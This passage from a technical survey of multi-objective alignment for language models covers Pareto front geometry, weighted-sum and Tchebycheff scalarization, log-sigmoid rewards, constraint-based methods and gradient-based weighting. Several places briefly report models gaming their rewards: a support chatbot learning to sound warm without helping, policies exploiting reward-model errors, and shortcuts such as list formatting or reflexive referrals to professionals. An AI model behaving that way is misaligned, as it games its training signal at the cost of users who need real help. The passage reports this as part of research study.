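$$\mathbf{J}(\pi_p) = p\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_A) + (1-p)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_C).$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the average scores move along the straight line from C to A. An even mix averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. So if a model can randomize, always giving B is no longer Pareto optimal, and the front no longer has a dent.

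The same argument works for any two policies, so every point on the line segment between two achievable score combinations is also achievable. The achievable set is therefore convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the set's boundary has a line through it (or a plane, with more objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. For a Pareto-optimal point, the weights that define this line can all be non-negative, so the point maximizes the weighted sum with those weights.

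Qiu and colleagues credit Lu and colleagues with proving that the achievable set is convex in reinforcement learning. They add that with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. On a rounded front, an end point might need a weight of zero.

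The answer therefore depends on which policies a model may use, so *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers each class of policies separately. Qiu and colleagues show that the guarantee does not hold for deterministic policies, which always act the same way in the same situation. A language model is deterministic if it always chooses its most probable next token.

Even then, the dent may matter little, because scores are also averages over prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts each allow the same three replies. A deterministic model that answers half the prompts with A and the other half with C also averages (0.5, 0.5). Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case from 1982, in which a policy that alternates between two extreme actions over time dominates one that always takes a compromise action.

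*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the front in its setting as a surface made of flat pieces. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and neighbouring corners differ in only one state. If each prompt is a state and each whole reply an action, moving to the next corner changes the reply to only one prompt. With thousands of prompts, the corners lie close together, and a dent in the options for one prompt has little effect on the average across prompts.

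### Ties and the KL penalty

Even when every trade-off is optimal for some weights, choosing the weights does not always determine which trade-off an algorithm returns. Without a KL penalty, A, C and every mix of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5 at equal weights. At any other weights, only A or only C is optimal. The mixes are therefore optimal only at equal weights, where an algorithm that returns one policy per preference vector will choose arbitrarily among A, C and the mixes.

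Luo and Pappas write that trying every weight vector isn't sufficient to construct the front, while Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums cover it. The two results are compatible because Qiu and colleagues count all the tied optima for each vector, but a training run returns just one. The missing points can still be built by mixing deterministic policies, and Luo and Pappas show that with $m$ objectives, no more than $m$ policies are needed.

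The KL penalty breaks the ties by making the optimal policy $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ unique. If every component of $\mathbf{J}$ includes the penalty, each point on the front is the only optimum for some preference vector. The table shows the optimal probabilities for the new example, with the same uniform reference policy as before.

| Weights | A, B, C at β = 0.1 | A, B, C at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 42.2%, 15.5%, 42.2% | 50%, 0%, 50% |
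| (0.51, 0.49) | 46.5%, 15.5%, 38.1% | 88%, 0%, 12% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 78.7%, 10.7%, 10.7% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, changing the weights moves the policy gradually from one end of the front to the other. At $\beta = 0.01$, nearly all of the change happens while the first weight is between about 0.48 and 0.52. If researchers tried eleven evenly spaced preference vectors, five would give reply A, five would give reply C and one would split evenly between them. The front would seem to have a hole in the middle, although the exact optimum covers that region.

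The equal-weights policy is mostly a mixture of extremes, giving A or C about 84% of the time even at $\beta = 0.1$.

### What the theorem assumes about language models

Zhong and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model can maximize the combined objective for every preference vector, and that it can represent every probability distribution over replies. They consider both assumptions easy to satisfy because language models are so expressive.

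The second assumption makes mixing possible, but it is demanding for a network of fixed size. Suppose one trained model writes detailed answers and another writes refusals. To imitate a coin flip between them, a single network must sometimes start a detailed answer and sometimes a refusal, then continue in the same style. Its next-token probabilities must depend on which of the two models was more likely to have written the text so far. Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities at every step doesn't achieve this, because a reply could begin as an answer and end as a refusal.

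A large enough network could learn both behaviours, but a network of the same size may not have room for them. The constraint is tighter when researchers train only a small set of added parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did. The set of scores that one network can reach may then have dents even though the set for unrestricted policies has none. A developer could avoid the problem by choosing between the two models at random for each conversation, but this requires storing both.

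The first assumption can fail even if the network is large enough. The weighted sum is well behaved as a function of the policy's probabilities, but training adjusts the network's parameters, and small steps can stall far from the best setting. This apparently happened in Rombach and colleagues' syntax-heavy run. A front assembled from such runs can have gaps whatever the shape of the true front.

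The proof also has a flaw, though its conclusion still holds for unrestricted policies. Zhong and colleagues treat the KL penalty of a mixture of two policies as the average of the two policies' penalties. It is usually smaller, so a mixture does better than the proof claims. For example, always giving A or always giving C has a divergence of 1.10 from the uniform reference, whereas an even mix of the two has a divergence of only 0.41.

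The theorem also covers DPO losses, where the coin-flip argument fails because a mixture of two policies can have a higher loss than the average of their losses. Averaging the policies' log-ratios works instead, since the DPO loss is convex in the log-ratios.

### Utility before or after averaging

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem is about average scores, while users receive individual replies. Under the even mix of A and C, half the users get a reply that scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the other half get the reverse. If the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, one user gets full instructions for something dangerous while another who asks the same question gets a refusal. Roijers and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where deciding by coin flip may be inappropriate.

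Whether the mix is better than B depends on when the scores are turned into a utility. Suppose a reply is only as good as its weaker quality, so its utility is $u(\mathbf{r}) = \min(r_1, r_2)$.

| | Even mix of A and C | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Utility of the average scores | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average utility of the replies | 0 | 0.4 |

The second row uses the scalarized expected return, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}])$, which averages the scores and then applies the utility. The third uses the expected scalarized return, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{r})]$, which applies the utility to each reply and then averages. The mix wins by the first criterion but loses badly by the second. When the utility is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree.

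Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a power plant. If the law limits the plant's total emissions over a year, clean days can make up for dirty ones, so only its average emissions matter. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, each day's emissions matter separately.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, relate the choice to how often someone experiences the policy's results. A company that processes many videos a day cares about average power use and delay, so it can average first. A patient who has a treatment once cares about the utility of that outcome. They argue that both kinds of effect can occur in the same problem. For example, one large dose of a toxic substance can harm a worker, and so can many small ones. Existing methods do not optimize for all these timescales together.

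A chatbot fits both descriptions. Its developer may care about average scores over millions of conversations, while a person asking one medical question cares about the reply they get. Papers in this literature plot fronts using average scores, so by default the fronts reflect the developer's view. These averages can't show whether a model in the middle of the front gives balanced replies or alternates between extremes. Researchers would have to plot the scores of individual replies to the same prompt to find out.

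A weighted sum can reach average scores better than B's, but it can never make B the most likely reply. The objection to weighted sums is therefore strongest when each reply has to be acceptable by itself, and the theorem does not resolve it in that case. Ordinary RLHF can still produce B if the designer uses $\min(r_1, r_2)$ as the reward for each reply. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would then give B about 96% of the time.

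According to Roijers and colleagues, the unsupported points on the Pareto front are needed only when the utility is nonlinear and the policies must be deterministic. Otherwise, the supported policies and mixtures of them are enough. This assumes the utility applies to average scores. If it applies to each reply instead, a policy such as B can be the best choice even when randomizing is allowed.

### The shapes of measured fronts

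Most of the fronts researchers have measured look convex. Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea, a single adjustable model, on helpfulness and harmlessness with weighted sums, and obtained smooth, convex fronts with three random seeds. Li and colleagues report the same for their hierarchical-experts method on tasks including assistance, summarization and safety.

When the plotted points come from weighted sums, a convex shape is weaker evidence than it seems that the true front is convex. Exact optima of weighted sums can't form a dent, because any point below the line between two others would have a lower weighted total than at least one of them. A dent in the true front would appear in the plot as a gap. Li and colleagues' fronts are somewhat better evidence, because part of their training used Tchebycheff scalarization, a nonlinear rule that can reach points inside a dent.

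Zhong and colleagues also tried both rules with DPO training. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 0.322 on one base model and 0.337 on another, compared with 0.317 and 0.334 for the Tchebycheff rule. If weighted sums could not reach large parts of the front, the nonlinear Tchebycheff rule should have covered more. However, these scores measure how accurately the model ranks labeled pairs, so they are weak evidence about the replies it writes.

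Gu and colleagues report poorer coverage. In their comparison on assistant and summarization tasks, every method except ParetoHqD covered only a limited part of the front, which they attribute to linear scalarization. They tested this explanation by selecting training replies from two datasets. In the original Anthropic data, the replies' scores formed a convex front. The second dataset was a subset they constructed to have a concave region, and the weighted sum selected no replies from that region.

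The geometry of supported points explains the second result, which concerns a fixed list of replies, so the theorem about randomized policies doesn't apply. The first result is evidence against concavity as the general explanation, because the weighted sum also covered the front poorly when it was convex. In that case, the more likely causes are overlapping training sets for neighbouring preference vectors and, for the reinforcement learning methods, poor training.

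Li and colleagues' own comparison is also ambiguous. When they replaced the Tchebycheff rule with a weighted sum, training often drifted towards the ends of the front and became unstable or collapsed. A concave front would push models to the ends, but so would a near-tie with a small KL penalty, and the instability suggests a problem with the optimizer. Poor optimization is clearer in Panacea, which produced a better front than eleven separate models trained on the same kind of weighted sum. The separate runs must therefore have missed better policies that a weighted sum could have selected.

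### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell a concave front from poor optimization, researchers need to use a method other than a weighted sum to find a model inside the gap.

1. Train models on weighted sums at closely spaced preference vectors, with several random seeds for each, and look for a gap. Suppose the models on either side score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9).
2. Search the gap with another method, such as Tchebycheff scalarization, using the same network and the same KL penalty.
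3. Find the weights at which the two neighbours tie, and compare the new model with them. Here the weights are equal and each neighbour's scores add up to 1.2.
4. Continue training the new model on the weighted sum at those weights.

If the new model scores (0.7, 0.7), its total is 1.4, so weighted-sum training should have found it and the gap is a failure of optimization. If it scores (0.55, 0.55), its total is 1.1, and choosing between the neighbours with equal probability would do better on average. Step 4 tests whether further training changes that result. If training raises the new model's total above 1.2, the earlier runs had stalled. If training repeatedly moves the model to one of the neighbours, the front for single networks probably curves inward between them.

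The scores in this test must include the KL penalty, because without it even exact optima can appear to form a dent. In the example with B at (0.4, 0.4) and $\beta = 0.1$, the equal-weights optimum averages 0.48 on each objective, while an even mix of the two single-objective optima averages 0.50. The mix scores higher only because it is further from the reference policy.

A smaller version of the experiment could use prompts with few enough possible replies to list in full. The formula for $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ would then give the exact front, so any shortfall from it must come from the network or its training.

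## Nonlinear rules for combining objectives

Another argument for nonlinear rules is that a weighted sum lets a large gain on one objective offset failure on another, whatever the shape of the Pareto front. Excellent instructions for something dangerous can therefore get the same total score as a moderately helpful and safe reply. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot that learns to sound warm without giving any real help, because warmth is easier to improve than helpfulness.

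Nonlinear rules limit how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another, either by giving the weaker score more influence or by setting a minimum for each score. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists both kinds among current methods for aligning language models.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall. Let $z_i^*$ be the best average score that any policy reaches on objective $i$ alone. Together these values form the ideal point, which usually no single policy can reach. The rule solves

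$$\min_\pi\; \max_i\; w_i\big(z_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

In the earlier dented example, A is at (1, 0), B at (0.4, 0.4) and C at (0, 1), so the ideal point is (1, 1). If the rule is applied to each reply separately with equal weights, it selects B, because B's largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for A and C. The rule selects B whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, although no weighted sum does. If the rule is applied to average scores instead, an even mix of A and C beats B, with a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25.

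The weights in the Tchebycheff rule set the ratio of the shortfalls, whereas in a weighted sum they are exchange rates between objectives. Where the front allows it, the weighted shortfalls are equal at the optimum, so weights of (0.8, 0.2) make the shortfall on the second objective four times the shortfall on the first. If the front is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), these weights put the Tchebycheff optimum at (0.8, 0.2) and the weighted-sum optimum at (1, 0). The ray in ParetoHqD expresses the same ratio.

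Chen and colleagues give the main theorem: a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it is a Tchebycheff optimum for some preference vector. The Tchebycheff rule can therefore reach every part of the front, including its non-convex parts, but it may return a policy that could improve on one objective without getting worse on the others. For example, scores of (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7) tie at equal weights because their largest shortfalls are the same.

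The maximum also makes training harder because the gradient depends only on the currently worst objective and jumps when another becomes the worst. Chen and colleagues report that the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the error tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many steps.

### The smooth version

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation:

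$$\min_\pi\; \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\big(z_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big)}{\mu}\right).$$

The smoothing parameter $\mu$ controls how closely this follows the maximum. The two differ by at most $\mu\log m$, which is 0.07 for two objectives at $\mu = 0.1$. At that setting, the scores (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7) no longer tie, because the first has a value of 0.37 and the second a lower, better value of 0.32.

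The gradient now includes every objective and gives the most weight to those with the largest weighted shortfalls. At (0.4, 0.7), the first objective gets about 82% of the weight. As $\mu$ grows, the rule approaches an ordinary weighted sum, so $\mu$ also determines how far one objective can compensate for another.

Qiu and colleagues adapted the smooth rule to reinforcement learning. They prove that, under certain conditions, it can still find every Pareto-optimal policy when all weights are positive, while excluding policies that are only weakly optimal.

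*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Tchebycheff rule to train policies that allocate a simulated city's resources, and its problems include some with non-convex Pareto fronts. It evaluates the policies deterministically, and non-convexity matters most for deterministic policies. The case for using the rule with language models is weaker, since in the Panacea experiments it covered slightly less hypervolume than the weighted sum.

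### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a different rule by asking what alignment should achieve. They call a reply good on an objective if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. The aim is a model that samples from the reference policy's replies as if they were known to be good. With a parameter $\beta$ for the strength of this condition, the target is

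$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty when the reward is $u(x,y) = \log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of beating the reference reply on objective $i$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference reply's score. If the judgements on different objectives are independent once the prompt and reply are fixed, the probability of being good on all of them is the product, and its logarithm is a sum:

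$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^m \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose one reply scores 4 points above the reference on the first objective and 2 points below it on the second, while another scores 1 point above it on both.

| Margins over the reference | Plain sum | Good on the first | Good on the second | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

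The plain sum gives the two replies the same score. With the log-sigmoid rule at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the second reply against the first by a factor of 4.6. Under this rule, an extra point on an objective adds less to the combined score the further the reply is above the reference on that objective. For the first reply, a small gain on the weak objective adds 49 times as much as the same gain on the strong one.

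The independence assumption is necessary because separate reward models don't capture how the judgements are related. But it doesn't affect the ranking here, because the first reply's joint probability is at most 0.12 and the second's is at least 0.46, whatever the relationship.

A high score on one objective can again compensate for a low score on the other when both are far below the reference, because the log-sigmoid curve is almost a straight line there. For example, margins of (−6, −2) and (−4, −4) give nearly equal values of −8.13 and −8.04. The rule therefore protects the weaker objective mainly when the stronger one is already near or above its reference.

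### Results with the log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in 2024 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. Each reward model had 220 million parameters. They compared the rule with a weighted sum, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best.

The rules were compared in RLHF and in best-of-$k$ sampling from up to 191 replies. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives.

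The log-sigmoid rule won more often with both methods. Differences in optimization can't explain its lead in best-of-$k$ sampling, because no training takes place. In RLHF, the rule led when the model stayed close to the reference policy, and its lead became much larger when the model moved further away and the weighted-sum version began to exploit errors in the reward models. The log-sigmoid versions also had more balanced scores.

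The definition of a win closely matches what the rule maximizes, so the test shows that the rule is better than a weighted sum at maximizing that objective. It doesn't show that users would prefer the resulting model.

Some of the benefit of the log-sigmoid reward appears even with a single objective. If two replies beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, training on the raw reward at $\beta = 1$ favours the second by a factor of about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward favours it by a factor of only 1.01. In single-reward experiments, the log-sigmoid reward made the model less likely to use two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

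### Projection Optimization

A nonlinear reward normally requires a new reinforcement learning run whenever the rule changes. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid this by turning a nonlinear goal into a series of weighted-sum problems. They start from the power mean,

$$\left(\sum_i w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where $s_i$ is the policy's average reward on objective $i$ minus the KL penalty. At $p=1$ this is a weighted sum. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to low scores, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ only the minimum counts. The user chooses a level $c$, and the target set contains every score combination whose power mean is at least $c$. The goal is to bring the policy's scores as close to this set as possible.

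1. Start with equal weights and find the best policy for the weighted sum.
2. Estimate its average scores and find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Use the direction from the scores to that point as the new weights.
4. Solve the new weighted-sum problem, average the results with those of earlier rounds, and repeat.

For example, suppose the target is at least 0.5 on both objectives and the current averages are (0.4, 0.2). The nearest point that meets the target is (0.5, 0.5), so the scores need to rise by 0.1 and 0.3, and the next weights are (0.25, 0.75).

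The theoretical version returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The practical version uses multi-objective decoding at every round, so it needs no further training once each objective has a model. It averages the directions instead of the scores, so it searches among weighted-sum policies and uses the nonlinear goal to choose the weights. Because the goal concerns average scores, meeting it doesn't ensure that each reply is balanced.

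Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds with Llama-2 7B, estimating average scores from 100 samples. In one experiment, the model had to satisfy two groups, one that used a power mean with $p = 0.5$ and one that required a minimum score on each objective. The alternative was a max-min variant trained by reinforcement learning on the lowest of three quantities: the two rewards and a weighted sum of their square roots. The table gives the distance to the target set, so lower is better.

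| Weights | Harmless and helpful: projection | Harmless and helpful: max-min | Harmless and humorous: projection | Harmless and humorous: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.230 | 1.073 | 0.408 | 0.992 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.577 | 1.171 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.261 | 0.708 | 0.429 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.204 | 0.619 | 1.342 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 0.121 | 0.406 | 0.208 |

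Projection Optimization came closer in seven of the ten settings. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), its distance was larger on both pairs of objectives (0.184 versus 0.121, and 0.406 versus 0.208). The two methods also optimized different things, because the max-min variant applied its rule to each reply, while the distance depends on averages.

The helpfulness results provide little evidence about serving two groups, because the second group's requirement hardly affected them. With only the first group's target, the distances were 0.229, 0.051, 0.015, 0.067 and 0.184, almost identical to those with both groups' targets.

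In a direct test of the minimum of two objectives, with one group, Projection Optimization averaged 1.097 for harmlessness and 1.297 for humour, while max-min training averaged 1.530 and 1.146. Xiong and Singh describe their results as better, but Projection Optimization's lower score (1.097) was below that of max-min training (1.146). When the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, Projection Optimization scored higher on both, with 0.034 and 0.497 against −0.135 and 0.393.

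### Floors on secondary objectives

Another approach improves one primary objective while keeping the others above a floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* combines this with a weighted sum, using a preference vector for some objectives and constraints for the rest. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, developed a version called MOPO that works directly on preference labels. (Xiong and Singh use the same abbreviation for their algorithm.)

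Let $P_i(\pi \succ \mu)$ be the probability that a labeler judging objective $i$ prefers a reply from $\pi$ to one from a comparison policy $\mu$. With objective 1 as the primary one, MOPO solves

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi\succ\mu) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_i(\pi\succ\mu)\ge b_i \text{ for } i \ge 2.$$

The algorithm gives each floor a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which rises while the policy is below the floor and falls while it is above. For fixed multipliers, the objective is a weighted sum of preference probabilities. Users set the floors, and the algorithm finds the weights that meet them.

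These floors apply to averages too. If reply A scores (1, 0) on the two objectives and reply C scores (0, 1), a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 0.4 on the second objective. It meets a floor of 0.4 even though every A reply scores zero on that objective.

Agnihotri and colleagues add two safeguards. They apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate of each probability, because estimates from limited data may be too high. They also periodically replace the reference policy with a recent version of the model.

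Since suitable floors are rarely known in advance, each floor is regularly reset to a fixed fraction of the level the model has just reached. This weakens the guarantee, because the floor then limits how fast an objective can decline but doesn't set a fixed minimum. For example, if the fraction is 0.9 and the level is 0.6, the first floor is 0.54, but if the model drops to that level, the next floor is about 0.49.

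The main language-model experiments used phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives normalized rewards for training on three objectives. One of the baselines, HaM, trains a varied set of policies to maximize hypervolume.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
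| MODPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| HaM | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

MOPO dominates every method here except Rewards-in-Context, which is slightly more harmless. Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, reports the same scores for MOPO and MODPO but lists Zephyr 7B as the starting model, so it is unclear which model produced the scores.

The thesis also covers larger models, with five runs per setting. On Zephyr 7B, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, while PARM, a method that uses one reward model for all objectives, scored 0.45 and 0.48. On Mistral 7B, PARM scored higher on helpfulness, 0.48 to 0.45, and both methods scored 0.47 on harmlessness.

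Floors are easiest to interpret when an objective has natural units, as reply length does. Another experiment in the thesis constrained reply length to a range, and the mean length stayed within it while helpfulness improved.

### Selecting pairs by the weaker score

MINT puts the nonlinear rule in the selection of training pairs and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

1. Sample eight replies at each turn of a conversation, using temporary instructions to make some more practical and others more supportive.
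2. Have a frozen language model score each reply from 0 to 1 on two objectives.
3. Choose the reply with the highest minimum score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, breaking ties by the sum.
4. Discard the pair if the minimums differ by less than 0.25, then train with DPO.

Suppose three replies score (0.95, 0.35), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) on two objectives. A sum would choose the first, while MINT chooses the second. Both reject the third, whose scores are equal but low. The rejected reply therefore isn't always the most lopsided one, although Tu and colleagues describe it that way.

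MINT was tested on emotional support with Llama 3.1 8B and on price negotiation with Gemma 3 27B. The two objectives measured task progress and warmth. The table compares each trained model with its starting model on single turns from held-out conversations.

| Task | Average weaker score | Average gap between scores | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.37 → 0.64 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 406 |
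| Negotiation | 0.583 → 0.657 | 0.177 → 0.135 | 103 |

In emotional support, the progress score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the warmth score from 0.47 to 0.71. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on human conversations. Over ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, MINT led by an average of 0.145 on the weaker score.

MINT's gains were smaller against more balanced models. The original Llama model, before fine-tuning, caught up with MINT by the fifth turn. In negotiation, MINT led by 0.077 on the first turn, but its average lead over eight turns was only 0.001. Tu and colleagues conclude that MINT corrects an imbalance in proportion to its initial size.

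These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using the minimum, because the alternatives weren't trained on pairs chosen by the sum. In the reward-consistency experiments, sampling and scoring new replies produced most of the improvement before any special selection rule was applied, and the same could be true here. The same judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also selected the pairs and graded the results.

### Learned rewards have no common zero

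The main objection to nonlinear rules is that they often compare reward levels that preference data do not determine. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so the labels fit equally well if reward $i$ is shifted by any offset $C_i(x)$, which can differ for each prompt and objective.

Unlike most nonlinear rules, a weighted sum is unaffected, because every reply to the prompt gains the same amount, $\sum_i w_i C_i(x)$. The last two rows below show the same two replies after adding 5 points to the second reward.

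| Rewards | Sum | Minimum | Log-sigmoid rule, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| (4, 3) | 7 | 3 | 0.94 |
| (1, 6) | 7 | 1 | 0.73 |

The two replies have equal sums both before and after the change. The minimum and a log-sigmoid rule with its reference fixed at zero both rank the second reply higher before the change and the first higher after it. Comparing replies cannot establish which version is right.

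Two experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid rule did worse than the raw reward when they used a reference of zero for every prompt. Xiong and Singh trained directly on the power mean, which requires non-negative rewards, so they replaced negative rewards with zero. This method gave the worst result in nine of ten settings. They suggest that the model got no learning signal where rewards had been set to zero.

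Tchebycheff scalarization partly avoids the objection. If the ideal point comes from the same reward models, it shifts by the same constant as the scores, so the shortfalls from it don't change. But equal shortfalls from the best achievable scores do not make two qualities equally acceptable. The result also depends on the rewards' units, as it does for weighted sums.

### Ways to set the zero

Wang and colleagues set the zero point of each reward by subtracting the score of a reference reply, which cancels $C_i(x)$ exactly. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that." A refusal can't serve as a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 replies per prompt and trained a model to predict a chosen percentile of their scores.

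The choice of reference then sets the trade-off between objectives, as the weights would in a weighted sum. Lowering the second reference by 5 points has the same effect as adding 5 to the second reward in the table, and reverses the ranking. A percentile of the model's own replies is also a relative standard, so if nearly all its replies to a prompt are harmful, the median reply is harmful too.

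Xiong and Singh's theory needs only one constant per objective because their goal concerns averages over all prompts. They set these constants by assuming that every objective has the same average reward under a known base policy. The user must still choose the target level. For the power mean, Xiong and Singh used 0.5 with helpfulness and 1.3 with humour.

Rules based on ranks or preference probabilities do not need a zero point for the reward. For example, MOPO's floor can require a model to win at least half its comparisons on harmlessness, whatever the reward scale. However, ranks ignore the size of differences. The last-ranked reply may be almost as harmless as the others if the question is about soup, but far more dangerous if it is about explosives. The strictness of the floor also depends on the comparison policy, since half the comparisons are easy to win against a model that often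 gives harmful replies.

Calibrated scores give each objective an absolute scale. MINT's judge for emotional support has examples that score practical help at about 0.1 to 0.2 for a question that only gathers information, around 0.5 for a generic suggestion, and about 0.9 for a specific step suited to the person. If the judge applies these scores consistently, they have the same stated meaning across prompts. But only the rubric's writers can decide whether 0.5 for help is as acceptable as 0.5 for warmth. Each of these scores is also a weighted average of three criteria, so a warm tone can still make up for poor timing.

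## Adapting the weights during training

A model learns some objectives sooner than others, but fixed weights don't adjust for this. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to call software tools, with equal weights on correct calls and correct formatting. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the formatting reward started to rise quickly only after that. Once nearly every reply earns the same correctness score, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, but with a fixed weight they still affect the update. GDPO's separate normalization doesn't help, because it scales those small differences up to the same size as real ones.

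An objective can also improve early in training and then get worse while the weighted total keeps rising. Some researchers therefore adjust the weights during training, based on either the objectives' gradients or statistics of the rewards, which require less compute.

### The shortest combination of gradients

Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in parameter space that raises its score fastest. A small step $\eta d$ changes $J_i$ by about $\eta\, g_i^\top d$, so the step helps every objective if $d$ has a positive inner product with every gradient. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for such a direction by solving

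$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i\alpha_i = 1.$$

The solution $d^*$ is the point closest to the origin among all convex combinations of the gradients. Every gradient satisfies $g_i^\top d^* \ge \|d^*\|^2$, because otherwise moving $d^*$ slightly towards $g_i$ would give a shorter vector. So if $d^*$ isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective.

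In this example, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, so the shortest combination uses equal weights. The last two columns give the change in each objective per unit of step size.

| Weights | Direction | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.68, 0.16) | +0.68 | −0.28 |

Both objectives improve whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. At 0.8, the second gets worse.

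That loss may be acceptable. Someone whose true preference vector is (0.8, 0.2) values the second step at 0.49 and the first at only 0.20. Avoiding such losses during training benefits that person only if it leads to a better final model.

### Pareto stationarity

MGDA stops when $d^* = 0$, which means that some convex combination of the gradients is zero. Such parameters are Pareto stationary, meaning that, to first order, no small step improves every objective at once. Pareto-optimal parameters are Pareto stationary, but the reverse doesn't always hold. For example, a model may have learned to refuse so often that its harmlessness score is at a peak. The harmlessness gradient is then zero, so putting all the weight on harmlessness gives the zero vector and MGDA stops, even if the model could become more helpful without becoming less harmless.

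Training on a fixed weighted sum also reaches a Pareto stationary point when it converges. At that point $\sum_i w_i g_i = 0$, which satisfies the stationarity condition with $\alpha = \mathbf{w}$. A proof that an adaptive method converges to a Pareto stationary point is therefore no reason to prefer it to fixed weights. MGDA takes no preference vector, so the stationary point it reaches depends on where training starts and the path it takes.

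### The cost with billions of parameters

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective, which means $m$ backward passes through the network instead of one. It also has to store all $m$ gradients, each with one entry per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, every extra gradient takes 14 gigabytes of memory.

In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) focus instead on the computation needed for the inner products between gradients. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, these take about $10^{12}$ operations, which they call infeasible. But training a model of that size takes roughly $6\times 10^{10}$ operations per token, so the inner products take about as much computation as training on 17 tokens, and the real obstacles are the backward passes and the memory.

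### PAMA: advantages instead of gradients

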